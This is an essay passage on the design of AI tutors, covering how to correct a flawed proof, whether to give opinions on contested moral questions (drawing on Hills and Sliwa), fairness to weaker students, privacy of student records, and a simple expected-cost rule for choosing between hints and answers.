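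Because the claim is true, the tutor can't refute it with a counterexample and has to test her reasoning instead. The same argument would show that if n² is a multiple of 4, then n is too, because n = 4k gives n² = 16k². But when n is 2, n² is 4, and 2 isn't a multiple of 4. She can check this without trusting the tutor.

When a student's proof fails, the tutor should say so plainly and show her where, but leave her to write a correct one. If the tutor only asks gentle questions, she may conclude that her proof was fine and that the tutor wanted more detail.

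The deciding factor in this case is that she can verify the error herself. The tutor should be as confident as the example warrants and should reread her proof in case it missed a line. If she still disagrees, it can ask which step of the comparison she rejects and suggest that she show both arguments to her teacher.

### Which side is right?

Suppose a student asks an AI tutor whether it is wrong to eat meat. She could reasonably take the tutor's word on whether animals feel pain, but many philosophers find it odd to believe that eating them is wrong just because someone says so. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses why this might be.

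Hills's own explanation is that morality calls for understanding why something is right or wrong, which people develop through practice. If a shopkeeper gives customers the correct change only because someone told her it was right, she does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills thinks the shopkeeper's action therefore lacks moral worth. Hills doesn't object to advice that people weigh for themselves. She also allows deference by children and by adults with good reason to distrust their own judgment, such as Karen Jones's character Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it.

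Her critics question how much follows from this. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony can give people knowledge but not understanding, but denies that they would be better off ignoring a reliable source. Relying on it may be less than ideal without being bad. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from testimony when speaker and listener work towards it together, so only testimony that asks for deference is a problem. A conversation with a good tutor could be cooperative in this way.

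*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) denies that moral testimony has any special problem. In one example, a couple wonders whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. They ask a friend, whose judgment may be better because she has no stake in the answer. If they keep deliberating after hearing her view, they may only persuade themselves of the answer that suits them.

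Sliwa does think it is a mistake to settle the question about meat by asking a friend, but her reason is that the question is controversial. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about it, so a friend who is generally reliable may not be reliable on this, and another equally reliable friend might say the opposite. She compares it to a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake, where the owner can't settle the matter by picking one expert.

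Both arguments imply that the tutor should not give a verdict on eating meat. If an AI turned out to be highly reliable on contested moral questions, Sliwa's objection to deferring would weaken, while Hills's would remain. But it is hard to see how a student could discover such reliability, because a moral verdict can never be checked the way an eclipse forecast can.

So the tutor should set out the best arguments on each side, ask which considerations the student finds most important, and press her on what follows from them. It can claim authority about facts and about what people have argued, but not about who is right, because she can't check its verdict. If she asks for its opinion anyway, it should explain why it won't give one. It can still point out bad arguments on either side, so withholding its opinion needn't imply that every view is equally good.

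Some moral questions are uncontested. If a child asks whether it is all right to bully a classmate, the tutor should say no and explain why. A question can also be settled even though the public disagrees about it. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that schools should promote belief in proportion to the evidence. On this principle, a tutor should present evolution as established, even if many people reject it. With political questions, the tutor often needs to separate the factual parts from the rest. How much money a tax would raise is a matter of evidence, perhaps with a wide margin of error, but whether the tax is fair depends partly on values.

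A tutor can influence a student's values without claiming any authority. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) studied how AI affects moral decisions. In its interviews, people who had received an AI's answers did not regard it as a definitive moral guide. Yet one participant who had considered an act "categorically wrong" said the AI had called the situation ambiguous and suggested that the act might be right if it saved five people. Even calling a question balanced can sway someone, so a tutor shouldn't do it just to seem neutral. A popular chatbot can also push millions of students in the same direction, and Favero and colleagues warn that chatbots could make students' thinking more uniform.

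### Stronger and weaker students

Answers on demand may do the most damage to students who are already struggling. Favero and colleagues argue that students with little confidence in their academic ability use AI to make up for it, then avoid challenges, become less confident and use AI more. They quote one student as saying, "I will never be better than AI." Theirs is a position paper, not an experiment, but the Maryland trial, despite its problems, also estimated a much larger loss for first-generation students.

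Weaker students can lose out when a tutor only asks questions. A hint that leaves a strong student one step from the solution may mean nothing to a student who doesn't know why factoring helps. That student may also be less likely to have someone at home who can explain it. Giving everyone the same hints therefore helps some students much more than others. Weaker students need more explanation, but they don't need the tutor to do more of their homework. Worked examples that leave out more steps as students improve provide that explanation and still give them work to do.

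Adapting can also be unfair. A tutor that rates a student as weak after one bad week may keep giving her easy problems and a lot of help, so she never gets a chance to show that she can do more. The tutor should regularly offer her a harder problem without help.

Schools also need to be careful with how they use the tutor's records. The Department for Education expects products to report to teachers how often pupils let the system do their thinking for them. A teacher could use these reports to find out who needs help, since struggling pupils will probably appear in them most often. But if the school treats this reliance as laziness, those pupils will learn to use another chatbot at home.

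### When the tutor doesn't know

A tutor has to work out what a student is trying to do and how much she already knows. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for risks in AI tutoring, draws on a distinction between instrumental help-seeking, which helps a student learn to do a task, and executive help-seeking, which just gets it done. "How do I do question 4?" could be either. The simplest solution is to ask the student. The woman with the loan has no reason to lie, but a pupil who wants her homework finished may say she is only checking her answer.

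A student's level is easier to test. Suppose half of a tutor's students can factor quadratics. Those who can will get a short test question right 90% of the time, and those who can't, 20% of the time. One right answer raises the chance that a student can factor from 50% to 82%, while one wrong answer lowers it to 11%. Two right answers raise it to 95%, provided that a lucky guess on one question doesn't make a lucky guess on the other more likely. The tutor can therefore learn a good deal from two quick questions, though only about factoring.

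A tutor would learn more from a long record of a student's work, but keeping one has drawbacks. The title *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* suggests that students can want a tutor to notice when they need help and still object to being watched. Favero and colleagues worry that students who know a system stores everything they write will be less willing to make the mistakes they need to make to learn. A tutor can use the answers to two test questions without storing them permanently.

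If the tutor still can't tell what a student wants, it has to compare the costs of guessing wrong. Let p be the chance that she is there to learn, S the cost of spoiling her practice with an answer, and W the cost of making someone wait who only needs the result. The tutor should start with a hint if:

p × S > (1 − p) × W

If spoiled practice is four times as bad as a short wait, it is better to start with a hint whenever p is above 20%. p will nearly always be above that for a school's homework tutor, and usually below it for a chatbot in a bank's app. For the nursing student, W includes the danger to a patient, so the tutor should answer even if she is very probably just revising.

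With adults, the tutor can often offer a choice between the answer and a hint instead of guessing which is better. Offering that choice on homework might defeat the purpose of the assignment, so the school should decide whether to allow it. When a wrong guess would do about the same harm either way, the tutor should start with the hint, because it can't take back an answer.
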